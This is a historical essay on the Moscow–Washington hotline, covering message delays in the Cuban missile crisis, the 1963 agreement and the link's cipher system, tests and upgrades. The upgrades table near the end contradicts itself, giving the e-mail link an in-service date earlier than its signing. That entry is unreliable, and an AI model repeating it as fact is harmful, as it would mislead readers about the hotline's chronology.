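# The Moscow–Washington hotline, its use in crises, and what it implies for AI crisis channels

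## Why messages took hours during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and one letter between their leaders took nearly twelve hours to get from one capital to the other. On 20 June 1963, the two countries agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, officially called the Direct Communications Link. The hotline is a direct text link between what are now the US and Russian governments. It has never been a telephone, though it is popularly remembered as a red one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for serious events involving AI systems, and the hotline is the obvious precedent for it.

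### The crisis in brief

On 15 October 1962 photographs from an American U-2 spy plane revealed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a small group of advisers, the Executive Committee or ExComm, and they argued in secret for most of a week about what to do. According to the *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy on 18 October and denied that there were Soviet weapons on the island. On the evening of 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery on television and declared a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

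The blockade took effect on the morning of 24 October. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in a chronology of the crisis, count sixteen of nineteen Soviet ships turning back. Work on the missile sites continued, and that day the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and missiles, moved for the first time to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest alert. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a long private letter that hinted at a way out. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, he wrote, Soviet military specialists would have no need to be there. In a broadcast the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

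The worst day was that Saturday, 27 October, when a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a major air strike on the Monday and an invasion a week later unless the Soviets disabled the missiles at once, according to minutes in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a volume in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. On Sunday Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles. Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade Cuba. He had also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador in secret that the American missiles in Turkey would soon be removed, according to Mullins (2013) in *Embassy Moscow*. The United States quietly removed them the following spring.

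### Hotlines, back channels and confidence-building measures

"Hotline" here means the dedicated text link of 1963. In 1962 the two governments had nothing like it. They sent formal letters through their embassies and also used several *back channels*, which are unofficial or private routes between governments. On 24 October, for example, Khrushchev asked to see an American businessman, William Knox. He kept Knox for more than three hours and told him that if the blockade stopped Soviet ships, he would eventually order the sinking of an American one.

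A back channel lets people speak frankly, but the listener has to guess whether the speaker has any authority. On 26 October a KGB officer who used the name Alexander Fomin and served as a counselor at the Soviet embassy in Washington took the ABC reporter John Scali to lunch. By Scali's account, Fomin suggested that the Soviets dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision and the United States pledge not to invade, though the two men later disagreed about who had proposed the deal. When Scali came back that evening with an encouraging answer, Fomin asked several times whether it came from high up. Kennedy, in turn, doubted the Russian conversations, and told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that they were "rather unofficial and unreliable".

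Before the crisis, the Kennedys had dealt with Khrushchev partly through Georgi Bolshakov, an official at the Soviet embassy. They dropped him once they concluded that Moscow had used him to pass on false reassurances about Cuba, according to an editor's note to a report by the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin (1962). Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin then became the main private channel.

A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step rivals take to lower the risk of war by mistake, by exchanging information or keeping in contact, without limiting their weapons. The hotline is one example, since it did not require either side to give up any missiles.

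### One letter, step by step

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October is the best-documented case, because the State Department volume gives a time for nearly every stage. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), with a covering letter from Gromyko to the ambassador, Foy Kohler. Khrushchev's letter was in Russian and was well over 2,000 words long.

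The embassy's staff first translated the message into English. Their telegram is marked 7 p.m., noon in Washington, so translation took roughly the first two and a quarter hours. They then encoded the translation and sent it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at 6 p.m. Washington time and the last at 9 p.m. According to a note in another printing of the telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it went on to the White House at 9:15 p.m. The whole trip took 11 hours and 32 minutes.

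Translation took only about a fifth of the total time. The first section arrived six hours after the time marked on the telegram, and the last arrived three hours later. Those nine hours included encoding, any wait for a circuit, and transmission. The volume doesn't give separate times for these steps, so it isn't clear whether the code room or the cable caused most of the delay.

Kennedy and his advisers also had to start with a hurried English translation in which one phrase was garbled and needed a later correction. The Russian original travelled by air pouch, and State Department linguists eventually made a more formal translation.

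The embassy was busy as well as slow. Mullins quotes Kohler recalling a week spent "delivering and receiving, translating, encoding and dispatching" a dozen major communications between the capitals. Washington did not tell Kohler's staff about the missiles until 21 October, the day before Kennedy's speech, so they had little time to prepare.

The delay varied from message to message, though popular accounts often generalize from this one letter. The Chicago radio station WBEZ, for example, says communications took 12 hours to receive, decode and translate, which is about right for 26 October. Messages could also be delayed after they reached Washington. Khrushchev's letter of 24 October reached the State Department at 9:24 p.m., according to Chang and Kornbluh's chronology, and Kennedy heard it read at 10:52 p.m., nearly an hour and a half later.

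### The Soviet embassy's cables

Much less is certain about how Soviet diplomats reported home. After seeing Robert Kennedy on the night of 27 October, Ambassador Dobrynin wrote the report now printed as *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). Its heading identifies it as a ciphered telegram, so the embassy enciphered the text before sending it. In a well-known story, as told in *The Secret Deal* on the educational website Awesome Stories, Dobrynin had no direct and secure way to reach Moscow quickly, so he had to call Western Union, the commercial telegraph company, which sent a messenger on a bicycle.

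The bicycle story is plausible, since a commercial company can carry ciphered text without being able to read it. But this is a second-hand retelling, and the word "ciphered" on the telegram doesn't show which route it took. Any figure for how many hours those cables took is a guess.

### What the delay did

The ExComm met at 10 a.m. on 26 October, seventeen minutes after the messenger had delivered Khrushchev's letter to the embassy in Moscow. Kennedy told the meeting that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out of Cuba. Later that day, he told Macmillan by telephone that the prospect of a settlement was still too vague to act on and that "hard decisions" would follow if there was no progress within 48 hours. He gave no sign of having read the letter, though American diplomats had held it since the morning.

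Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's second message at 5 p.m. on 27 October (10 a.m. in Washington), just over 24 hours after he sent the first. The first letter had taken nearly half that time to reach the White House, so officials there had had it for less than 13 hours, most of them at night, and Kennedy had not yet answered it when the second arrived.

Kennedy's advisers now had two inconsistent offers and no good way to ask which one counted. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that hard-liners in Moscow had issued the public offer to sink the private one. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, suspected a stalling tactic. Kennedy thought the rapid succession of proposals gave cover for continued work on the missile sites. At one point Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted the times checked because two of Khrushchev's statements contradicted each other and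 he was unsure which had come first.

A faster line would probably have helped somewhat, though less than the twelve-hour figure suggests. Kennedy's reply left at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, almost 23 hours after the first letter had reached the White House. Deciding on an answer took about twice as long as the letter's journey. Moscow was no quicker. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October answered one that Kennedy had sent about 32 hours earlier, and transmission can explain only part of that gap.

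In an analysis written on 27 October, the CIA thought the most likely explanation for the second letter was that Soviet leaders had come to believe, some time after sending the first, that the United States was about to act against the bases. If so, a quick, friendly acknowledgement on the 26th might have calmed them and prevented the second letter, but it would have made no difference if Bundy's theory about the hard-liners was right. The American documents don't show which explanation is correct.

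### Radio as the fast route

By 27 October neither leader was relying on the embassies alone. Khrushchev's staff delivered the Russian text of his second letter to the American embassy at the same hour as the letter was broadcast. The broadcast reached Kennedy much sooner, and he read pieces of it aloud as they came into the ExComm's meeting.

This route was faster, but the text arrived in fragments, and some of those in the room thought Khrushchev was asking about bases in all of NATO when his actual proposal concerned missiles in Turkey. The message was also public. Kennedy complained that he now had no chance to talk privately to the Turks about the missiles, which he had long considered obsolete. The Turkish government called the trade inconceivable in a press statement while the ExComm was still meeting.

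Kennedy used the same method that evening, sending his reply by telegram to Moscow, by hand to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and to the press. The reply took up the terms of the 26 October letter and put off the broader questions raised in the second letter.

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin in his office at 7:45 p.m. to discuss Turkey. In his memorandum, Kennedy insisted that no deal was possible, but in a sentence that was crossed out, he wrote that he was sure these matters could be resolved after four or five months. This secret assurance could not be sent by radio.

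He also told Dobrynin that Washington would have to make decisions within 12 or possibly 24 hours, and he wanted a commitment by the next day. A reply that took as long as the letter of 26 October would have used up the full 12 hours. Khrushchev again broadcast his reply by radio. TASS, the Soviet news agency, released an official English text, printed as *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), so the Americans did not have to wait for a translation either.

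Kennedy answered Khrushchev's broadcast without waiting for the official copy. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), he wrote that he was "replying at once to your broadcast message". The White House released the reply at 4:35 p.m., but the telegram meant to deliver it to Moscow is marked 5:03 p.m.

| Message | Route | Washington time | Time taken |
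|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev to Kennedy, 24 October | Through the State Department | Arrived 9:24 p.m., read to Kennedy 10:52 p.m. | 1 h 28 min inside Washington; journey from Moscow unknown |
| Khrushchev to Kennedy, 26 October | US embassy in Moscow, then coded telegram in sections | 9:43 a.m. to 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |
| Khrushchev to Kennedy, 27 October | Moscow radio, with a copy to the US embassy | Broadcast at 10 a.m. | Read aloud in the White House during that morning's meeting |
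| Kennedy to Khrushchev, 27 October | Telegram, Soviet embassy in Washington, press | Telegram timed 8:05 p.m. | Arrival unknown |
| Robert Kennedy to Dobrynin, 27 October | Private meeting, then ciphered telegram | Met at 7:45 p.m. | Arrival in Moscow unknown |
| Khrushchev to Kennedy, 28 October | Moscow radio and TASS | Kennedy's answer released at 4:35 p.m. | Kennedy answered before the official text arrived |

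### Dangers that speed could reduce, and dangers that it could not

The clearest case for a direct line arose on the morning of 27 October, when the under secretary of state, George Ball, pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the quarantine zone extended. A Soviet tanker, the *Graznyy*, was then about 600 miles out, and American ships were preparing to use force at the quarantine line if it refused to stop. Kennedy agreed to ask U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, to tell the Soviet delegation in New York where the line was, and the delegation would presumably tell Moscow. A short message between the two governments could have removed the uncertainty.

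It is less clear that a direct line would have helped with a second U-2. That afternoon the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, reported that the plane had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error, and that Soviet fighters had taken off from a base near Wrangel Island. The Soviets could easily have mistaken the flight for a last reconnaissance before an attack. A direct line would have allowed a prompt private explanation, which might have helped. But Kennedy chose to keep the incident quiet unless the Soviets publicised it, so it isn't clear that he would have sent one.

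No link between the capitals could have saved the U-2 shot down over Cuba, because such a link doesn't reach the crew of a missile battery. It could only have helped afterwards, by letting Kennedy ask whether Moscow had given the order. But at nine that evening, Kennedy declined to approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the loss, which his brother had already raised with Dobrynin.

The submarines posed the same problem at sea. According to Chang and Kornbluh, naval intelligence reported on 24 October that a Soviet submarine was between two ships nearing the blockade line. McNamara said the navy had orders to use antisubmarine tactics, including small explosives, to keep it from interfering. Kennedy asked whether they could avoid a first exchange with a submarine, and McNamara answered that the danger to American ships was too great. Three days later, American ships dropped such explosives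 near B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, and its response depended on the officers on board.

Commanders could also add to the danger by communicating. When the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, its head, General Thomas Powers, sent his commanders uncoded messages on his own authority about how well the preparations were going. He wanted the Soviets to know, and the signal travelled quickly. Allies were another difficulty. The article *Warsaw Pact* describes a secret cable in which Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded. According to the article, the crisis taught Soviet leaders how easily they could lose control of events when local actors had their own aims.

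Sending messages faster does not make them more honest, either. Gromyko made his denial to Kennedy in person. On 23 October Dobrynin told Robert Kennedy that as far as he knew there were no missiles in Cuba, which suggests that an envoy can mislead because his own government has not told him the truth. Even a true message can be misunderstood if the recipient does not understand the sender. Khrushchev's son, writing in American Heritage, thought that differences of tradition and culture left both leaders unable to judge how their decisions would affect the other side.

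For the first week of the crisis, the Americans had a working channel to Moscow but preferred not to use it, and this silence lasted far longer than any telegram took. On 17 October Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged a private letter to Khrushchev before any military action. Mullins reports that the ExComm rejected the idea after Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen decided that nobody could word such a letter without Khrushchev outmaneuvering them.

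Still, some officials saw during the crisis itself that the connection needed improvement. On 26 October, the day Khrushchev's letter took hours to arrive, an ExComm planning group wrote a paper on what the United States might negotiate with Moscow. Its list of safeguards against miscalculation included "direct communication facilities" between the two national command centers. Others had proposed this before 1962 without result.

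## How the crisis led to the agreement of June 1963

Americans had been proposing a direct link since 1958, and both governments had proposed versions of it in Geneva months before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. They did not sign an agreement until June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended, and popular histories usually treat the hotline as a product of the crisis. Maranzani (2013), for example, writes in *In Case of Emergency* that it "had its origins in the Cuban Missile Crisis".

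### Schelling, Gorkin and Smith

The idea of a hotline came from worry about surprise attack. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against such an attack in 1954. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss the problem, without conclusive results, according to a State Department narrative reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

That same year two Americans separately took up the idea of a direct link between the leaders. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) credits Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin with first proposing it to American officials. Schelling, a Harvard professor, studied how two countries could stumble into a nuclear war that neither wanted. If each government fears that the other will strike first, and knows that the other has the same fear, a false alarm could push one of them to attack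 to avoid being hit first. A direct link lets a leader ask about the alarm, or explain it, before anyone acts on it. Schelling later credited *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by Peter George, with making governments more aware of the value of direct contact.

Gorkin edited *Parade*, a magazine that came with many American Sunday newspapers. In the issue of 20 March 1960 he published an open letter to President Eisenhower and Khrushchev headed "RE: ACCIDENTAL WAR", according to This Day in Quotes. He ended it by asking whether a world must be lost for want of a telephone call. That year he also raised the idea in person with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate. Simon and Simon report that both expressed interest.

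Gerard Smith, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in the late 1950s, proposed direct links between Washington and Moscow. Other officials in the department objected, as did the American military and the Kremlin.

### The telephone that Kennedy did not mention

In 1961 the proposal got as far as the secretary of state. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, had set up a panel under Schelling to study war by miscalculation, and it recommended a secure telephone line between the two heads of government. McCloy took this to Dean Rusk, who approved it and suggested that Kennedy raise it with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit that June. George McGhee, the State Department's counselor, described this in a memorandum in *Volume V, Soviet Union* of the department's *Foreign Relations* series.

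Kennedy never raised the telephone link at the summit. On 7 June, when Charles Bohlen briefed the department's planners on the meeting, McGhee asked whether the president had discussed the link, and Bohlen said no. McGhee had heard that Kennedy had too much else to talk about.

McGhee tried again two weeks later. He expected a crisis over Berlin that year, perhaps with some violence, and thought that at its height each side would be trying to judge whether the other was about to attack. A government that decided an attack was probable might well strike first. He wanted the ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, to put the proposal directly to Khrushchev while the department worked out how to run a line to the embassy there. He also thought that merely raising the subject would show Khrushchev that Washington believed a Berlin crisis could escalate into general nuclear war, which might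 make him more careful.

McGhee addressed his memorandum to Foy Kohler, then the assistant secretary for European affairs, who initialed it. Sixteen months later, Kohler was ambassador in Moscow and had to rely on the slow embassy telegrams.

### A clause in two disarmament plans

The proposal next appeared in the disarmament talks. In September 1961 Kennedy presented the United Nations with a program for "general and complete disarmament". It called for an international commission to study ways of reducing the risk of war, including the risk from "failure of communication". On 18 April 1962 the United States went further in a draft treaty outline submitted to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The outline called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the secretary-general of the United Nations. By then, according to Simon and Simon, Khrushchev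 had privately repeated his interest.

The Soviet Union's own draft treaty, of March 1962, had no provisions on accidental war. On 16 July, however, Soviet negotiators added amendments that called for better communications between heads of government and with the secretary-general, much as the Americans had. (Simon and Simon put the Soviet text in June, but the State Department narrative gives an exact date.)

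Three months before the crisis, the two governments already agreed on paper that their leaders needed a better connection. But each had made it part of its own plan to dismantle the world's armed forces, and the Soviets would not separate it from the rest of their plan. The two countries would therefore have had to agree on disarmament before they could set up the connection.

### Who resisted, and why

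Diplomats and military officers reportedly disliked the idea of the president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. They had a point, even if the objection may sound territorial. Simon and Simon argue that very fast exchanges between leaders leave no time for the valuable information that slower diplomatic contacts can provide.

It is hard to tell how much this resistance mattered. The State Department papers of June 1961 show little sign of it. Rusk had approved the telephone, and McGhee wanted to move urgently. Perhaps the objectors made their case elsewhere, or had already lost the argument within the department.

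Kennedy's own lack of urgency is much better documented. At a press conference on 23 July 1962, a reporter asked whether he was making progress toward a direct telephone line to Khrushchev for emergencies. Kennedy answered that he had not done that, and added, "I think the problem is not at the present time communications" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He said the two governments understood each other but differed. His negotiators had proposed better communications in April, and the Soviets had proposed them a week before he spoke.

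A moment later, Kennedy told the reporters that the history of the century showed the dangers of governments misunderstanding each other, so he would keep seeing Ambassador Dobrynin. He seems to have thought that contact through ambassadors was enough.

### From the crisis to the signature

The ExComm's planners had already returned to the idea during the crisis. On 12 December, about six weeks after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the United States gave the Geneva committee a working paper on reducing the risk of war, including through communications links between major capitals. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2024) highlights the working paper's argument that governments can easily misread one another and see provocation where nobody intended any.

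The most important change to the American proposal was that governments could now adopt the measures as a group or one at a time, so Moscow could accept the link and reject everything else.

They also declined to list every situation in which a leader might use the link. They generally wanted to keep it for emergencies, such as a military crisis that appeared to threaten either country directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation, but they added that using it for other matters would not make it less effective. Leaving this open probably helped, since the negotiators did not have to agree on what counted as an emergency.

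The Soviet Union took almost four months to answer the proposal. On 5 April 1963 it announced its immediate acceptance, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*, an earlier version of Miller's essay. Negotiators then spent eleven more weeks settling the route of the circuits, the supply of machines, the encoding and the division of costs.

The proposal changed considerably before it was agreed. Schelling's panel had wanted a telephone, but the two governments chose written messages, partly because they feared that a leader on the telephone might speak in anger or be misheard through a translator. The agreement created a single link between the two governments. It left out the secretary-general, whom both sides had included in 1962, and the other "major capitals" of the December paper.

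Charles Stelle for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. Apart from its technical annex, it is only a few sentences long. *Memorandum of Understanding* (Federation of American Scientists, 1963) commits the two governments to set up the link "as soon as technically feasible". Each government is responsible for the arrangements on its own territory and must keep the link working continuously. Each must also promptly deliver any message it receives to its head of government, but neither is required to send messages.

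In a statement that day, the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963), Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". He described it as a first step toward reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation, and hoped that broader agreements would follow. This was consistent with his answer the previous July that a link could help with accidents and misunderstandings even if the two governments still disagreed about Berlin.

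### Why the hotline was easy to agree

The hotline required very little of either side. It used ordinary telegraph equipment. The United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of English-language terminals and received four Russian-language sets in return, all free of charge and with a year's spare parts. The two countries' duties were the same, with the main exception that the United States supplied the encoding equipment for Moscow and the Soviet Union paid for it.

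The agreement didn't require either country to give up weapons or change its war plans. Inspectors were unnecessary because each side could test the link by sending a message and waiting for a reply. A leader who didn't trust a message could ignore it.

The lack of inspection probably mattered most. At Vienna, Khrushchev had told Kennedy that arms inspections would be a form of espionage until they agreed on complete disarmament. The American program of 1961 had also asked for observation posts at major transport centers and air bases, which would have put foreign observers at sensitive Soviet sites.

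Other measures on the lists fared no better. Both governments had proposed advance notice of military movements, but the Soviets had coupled it with a ban on joint maneuvers, which would have stopped NATO's exercises. The Cuban crisis was as good an argument for observers and advance notice as for a direct link, since those measures could also have calmed fears of a surprise attack. Yet only the link had become an agreement by June 1963. The crisis can explain why the two governments wanted to act that winter, but the terms of the hotline explain much better why they chose it over the other measures.

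The test-ban treaty of the same summer took far longer to negotiate. When Kennedy took office, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 without agreement, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Inspection was a major obstacle. In July 1962 American officials were still studying how well distant instruments could distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and what inspectors would have to do.

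A year later, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he hoped for a ban at least where the parties agreed that "on-the-ground inspection is not required". The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The test ban also became possible once the negotiators set aside the part that needed inspectors. It still restricted what each country could do with its weapons, and Kennedy had to submit it to the Senate, whereas the hotline agreement took effect the day it was signed.

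In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that the Kennedy administration had alienated allies by opening a hotline with an enemy before opening one with a friend.

### What the crisis changed

The documents show that the idea of a hotline predated the crisis. Rusk had approved a leader-to-leader telephone sixteen months before the crisis, and by July 1962 both governments had included better communications in their disarmament proposals. This evidence is more consistent with Miller's account, in which the idea had failed to catch on since 1958 and the crisis suddenly made it attractive and feasible.

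The American papers contain little evidence of determined opposition to the plan after 1961. They show instead that the president had other things to discuss at Vienna and saw no communications problem in July 1962, and that the two governments had tied a small practical measure to an enormous one. The plan was also unfinished when the crisis came, because negotiators still had to change the proposed telephone line to a text link and decide whom it would connect.

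The two governments might have agreed to the link without the crisis, because their positions were already close. But general disarmament had no realistic prospect, so neither did the link while it was part of the disarmament proposals. After October 1962 the Americans offered it separately, and the two governments signed an agreement just over six months after that offer. This is good evidence that the crisis brought the agreement forward, perhaps by years.

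Soviet motives are less clear. Khrushchev had shown interest in a direct link since 1960, so he may not have needed Cuba to persuade him that it was useful. But Moscow was now willing to accept the link without the rest of the disarmament program. The American documents don't show whether the crisis had frightened Soviet leaders into this or they simply liked an offer that required almost nothing of them.

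## How the link carried a message

The technical annex to the June 1963 *Memorandum of Understanding* describes a fairly ordinary telegraph service. Each capital had a terminal with teleprinters, machines that print text as someone types it far away. Two circuits joined the terminals, and each could carry messages in both directions at once. The leaders' messages went by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The operators used a radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, to coordinate their work, and they could switch the leaders' messages to it if the cable failed.

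The United States paid the rent on the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the rent for the stretch between London and Helsinki equally.

The link opened on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the signing. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives 13 July, but according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed history on a blog about secure communications, that is the day the United States sent its teleprinters to Moscow. The Soviet machines did not reach Washington until the second half of August.

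Each government had promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The memorandum sets no time limit and doesn't say which building should house each terminal. The Americans put theirs in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon, and the White House had no connection of its own until June 1967. The Moscow terminal was supposed to be in the Kremlin, near the premier's office. But Leonid Brezhnev, who became the Communist Party's leader in 1964, once told American journalists that it was across Red Square in the party's headquarters.

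### From one leader's desk to the other's

An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Hot Line* (1985), describes how a message from the president went from the White House to a long, narrow room in the Pentagon by secure telephone, by electronic transmission or by hand. The officer in charge had the door locked and telephoned the White House to check that the message was genuine. An operator then typed it in English into a machine that encrypted it as it was typed. In Moscow, Soviet staff decrypted the English text and translated it. Soviet messages were sent in Russian and went through the same process in reverse.

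The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, according to *Cryptolog* (1983), an in-house journal of the National Security Agency. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, which was well over 2,000 words long, would have taken a little more than half an hour to print. It actually took nearly twelve hours to reach the White House, including translation.

The receiving side translated the messages. At the Pentagon, an officer called the presidential translator first translated the Russian by sight to judge how urgent the message was. If it could not wait, he called the president on a secure line and gave him the translation. If there was a little more time, he wrote a rough version and sent it to the White House. He and State Department translators then prepared the official translation.

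The hotline gave the president a quick translation, but he did not have to rely on it for long. The Russian original arrived first, so a translator could check it whenever a word seemed odd. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers had only the embassy's hurried English translation to work from.

The president also had unusually direct control of the terminal. Its crew normally worked under the command center's senior officer, but when a real message arrived they answered only to the president. In *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985), the White House called the link a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" of communication between the two heads of government. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the directive required two people to act together at every terminal so that nobody could release a message by accident. Only the president could approve a message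 or disclose that anyone had used the link.

### One-time tape

The governments protected the messages with a method called one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character by five positions on a strip of paper tape, each with or without a hole. A character might be 11000 in ones and zeros. The encryption machine also read a second tape of random characters, called the key, and compared the two tapes position by position. It sent a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed. If the key character was 01101, the machine sent 10101. The receiving terminal had an identical key tape, and comparing 10101 with 01101 in the same way gives back 11000.

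An eavesdropper who intercepts 10101 can't work out the original character. Each of the 32 possible characters would produce 10101 under exactly one of the 32 possible keys, and all the keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper has no reason to prefer one original over another. The same is true of a whole message, because any text of the same length could have produced the intercepted one under some key. A faster computer doesn't help, because trying every key would produce every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent.

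The encryption is secure only if the key on the tape is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. If an operator reused a tape, an eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted messages to cancel out the key. That would leave a mixture of the two original texts, which a codebreaker could often separate. The operators therefore destroyed each tape after use.

Secrecy depended entirely on the tape, so the machine could be an ordinary commercial product. The governments chose the ETCRRM II, which a company in Oslo sold for about $1,000. Neither side had to show the other its cipher machines, and taking the Norwegian one apart would have revealed nothing about how American or Soviet codes worked. The governments followed the same policy in 1980, when they replaced the Norwegian machines with West German ones.

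Each government also made the key tapes for its own outgoing messages, so neither had to rely on the other's tapes to protect what it sent. Crypto Museum attributes this arrangement to Soviet insistence. Although the link was built to bypass the slow route through the embassies, it still needed them to deliver its keys. American couriers took tapes to the embassy in Moscow, whose staff handed them over to the Soviet terminal, and the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered Soviet tapes to the Pentagon. The machines encrypted test messages as well as real ones, so the terminals used up tape every day.

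### Why the leaders typed

A telephone had other drawbacks besides the anger and mistranslation that worried the negotiators. Someone on the telephone has to respond at once, whereas a written message gives its recipient time to consult advisers and draft a reply. The message also leaves both governments with a record of the exact words.

Voice was also technically difficult, because engineers in the 1960s could barely encrypt speech well enough for conversations at this level. Better methods appeared in the mid-1970s, but they were national secrets that the United States could not share with the Soviet Union.

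The technical obstacle was probably not the only reason the hotline carried no voice. Reagan raised the possibility of voice communications in 1982 and 1983, according to *Cryptolog*, but the agreement he reached in 1984 added only pictures and documents. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a telephone line, the Direct Voice Link, but they kept it separate from the hotline and meant it for routine business. Officials usually schedule calls in advance so that interpreters can be present. The written link remained the one for crises, which suggests that officials valued the slower form for its own sake.

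The reader of a typed message can't tell who wrote it, a disadvantage that the usual accounts overlook. A teleprinter would not have settled McGeorge Bundy's doubts in October 1962 about who was in charge in Moscow.

### Tests every hour

Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow sent one every odd hour. The first American test, on 30 August 1963, was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the numerals. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sunset over the city.

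The two sides agreed to keep politics out of the test messages. The Pentagon sent the rules of golf, an account of chili and the rules of the National Football League. Moscow sent passages on ancient machines for lifting water and on Russian hairstyles of the seventeenth century. These messages tested the translators as well as the wires. The Soviets did not play golf, so a Russian translator had to work out from the words alone what a rule about a ball in a burrowing animal's hole meant.

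Six two-person teams, each led by a commissioned officer, staffed the Pentagon terminal in eight-hour shifts. The Soviet operators were civilians. Technicians at the relay stations also wrote to each other about the state of the circuits, and the Soviets often began with "Good morning, esteemed colleagues". The technicians exchanged congratulations on the Fourth of July and on the anniversary of Sputnik, the first satellite. They could not read the leaders' messages, because only the terminals could decrypt them.

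### Cut cables and the satellites that followed

The cable was the link's weak point, and *Cryptolog* lists four accidents that affected it in the early years. A fire in a Baltimore manhole put the line out of service for a time, a Finnish farmer dug up the cable with his tractor, and a fishing trawler and a bulldozer in Copenhagen each cut it. The radio circuit took over each time, as the annex intended. But atmospheric interference could disrupt the radio, and both circuits depended on equipment in other countries.

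These accidents led to a 1971 agreement on satellites, the first of three major upgrades. Some of the changes took years to enter service, and accounts of the hotline often mix up the dates.

| Equipment | Agreement signed | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Teleprinters, by cable and radio | 20 June 1963 | 30 August 1963 |
| Satellite circuits | 30 September 1971 | January 1978 |
| Facsimile | 17 July 1984 | 1986 |
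| E-mail | 30 October 2008 | 1 January 2008 |

The 1971 agreement created two satellite circuits, one through the commercial Intelsat system and the other through the Soviet Molniya satellites. Each country built ground stations to work with the other's choice of satellite. The operators gave up the radio circuit, kept the cable as a backup, and sent every message over all three remaining routes at once. The agreement did not add a telephone, and the speed stayed at 66 words a minute. Some writers have concluded that it did add one, probably because it specifies circuits of "telephone band-width".

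The Molniya satellites were awkward to use. A satellite above the equator can't be seen from the far north of Russia, so the Molniya satellites flew in long loops that took them high over the northern hemisphere. Four of them took turns, so about every six hours the American station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had to switch from one to the next, which usually interrupted that circuit for 14 to 20 seconds.

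Even so, the station was very reliable. *Cryptolog* reports only 35 minutes of lost service in 1983. The longest outage to that point came in July 1982, when lightning struck inside the station's fence, and technicians restored service within seven minutes. These figures come from the station's side of the system, so they are limited evidence about the Soviet stations or the final delivery of messages to a leader.

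### Facsimile and e-mail

One scanned copy of the 1984 *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* has 1981 misprinted in its heading. The signature block is dated 17 July 1984, another copy has that date throughout, and negotiations began only after Reagan proposed the upgrade in May 1983.

Fax let the leaders send maps, charts and photographs as well as text. According to the Associated Press report, they could use it to warn each other about a stray plane or submarine. In October 1962, a one-page map could have shown the Soviets how far the American quarantine zone extended.

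The encryption worked on the same principle as before, but the random key was now stored on floppy disks. The United States sold Moscow the machines, and the sale made the talks harder than those of 1963. A State Department source told the Associated Press that American negotiators often had to consult their security experts because the Soviets were asking for more advanced technology than the hotline needed.

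Installation was complete by the summer of 1985, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, but a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) dates the upgrade's completion to 1986. The testing period probably explains the difference. The crews ran the old teleprinters alongside the fax machines until 1988, then switched the teleprinters off.

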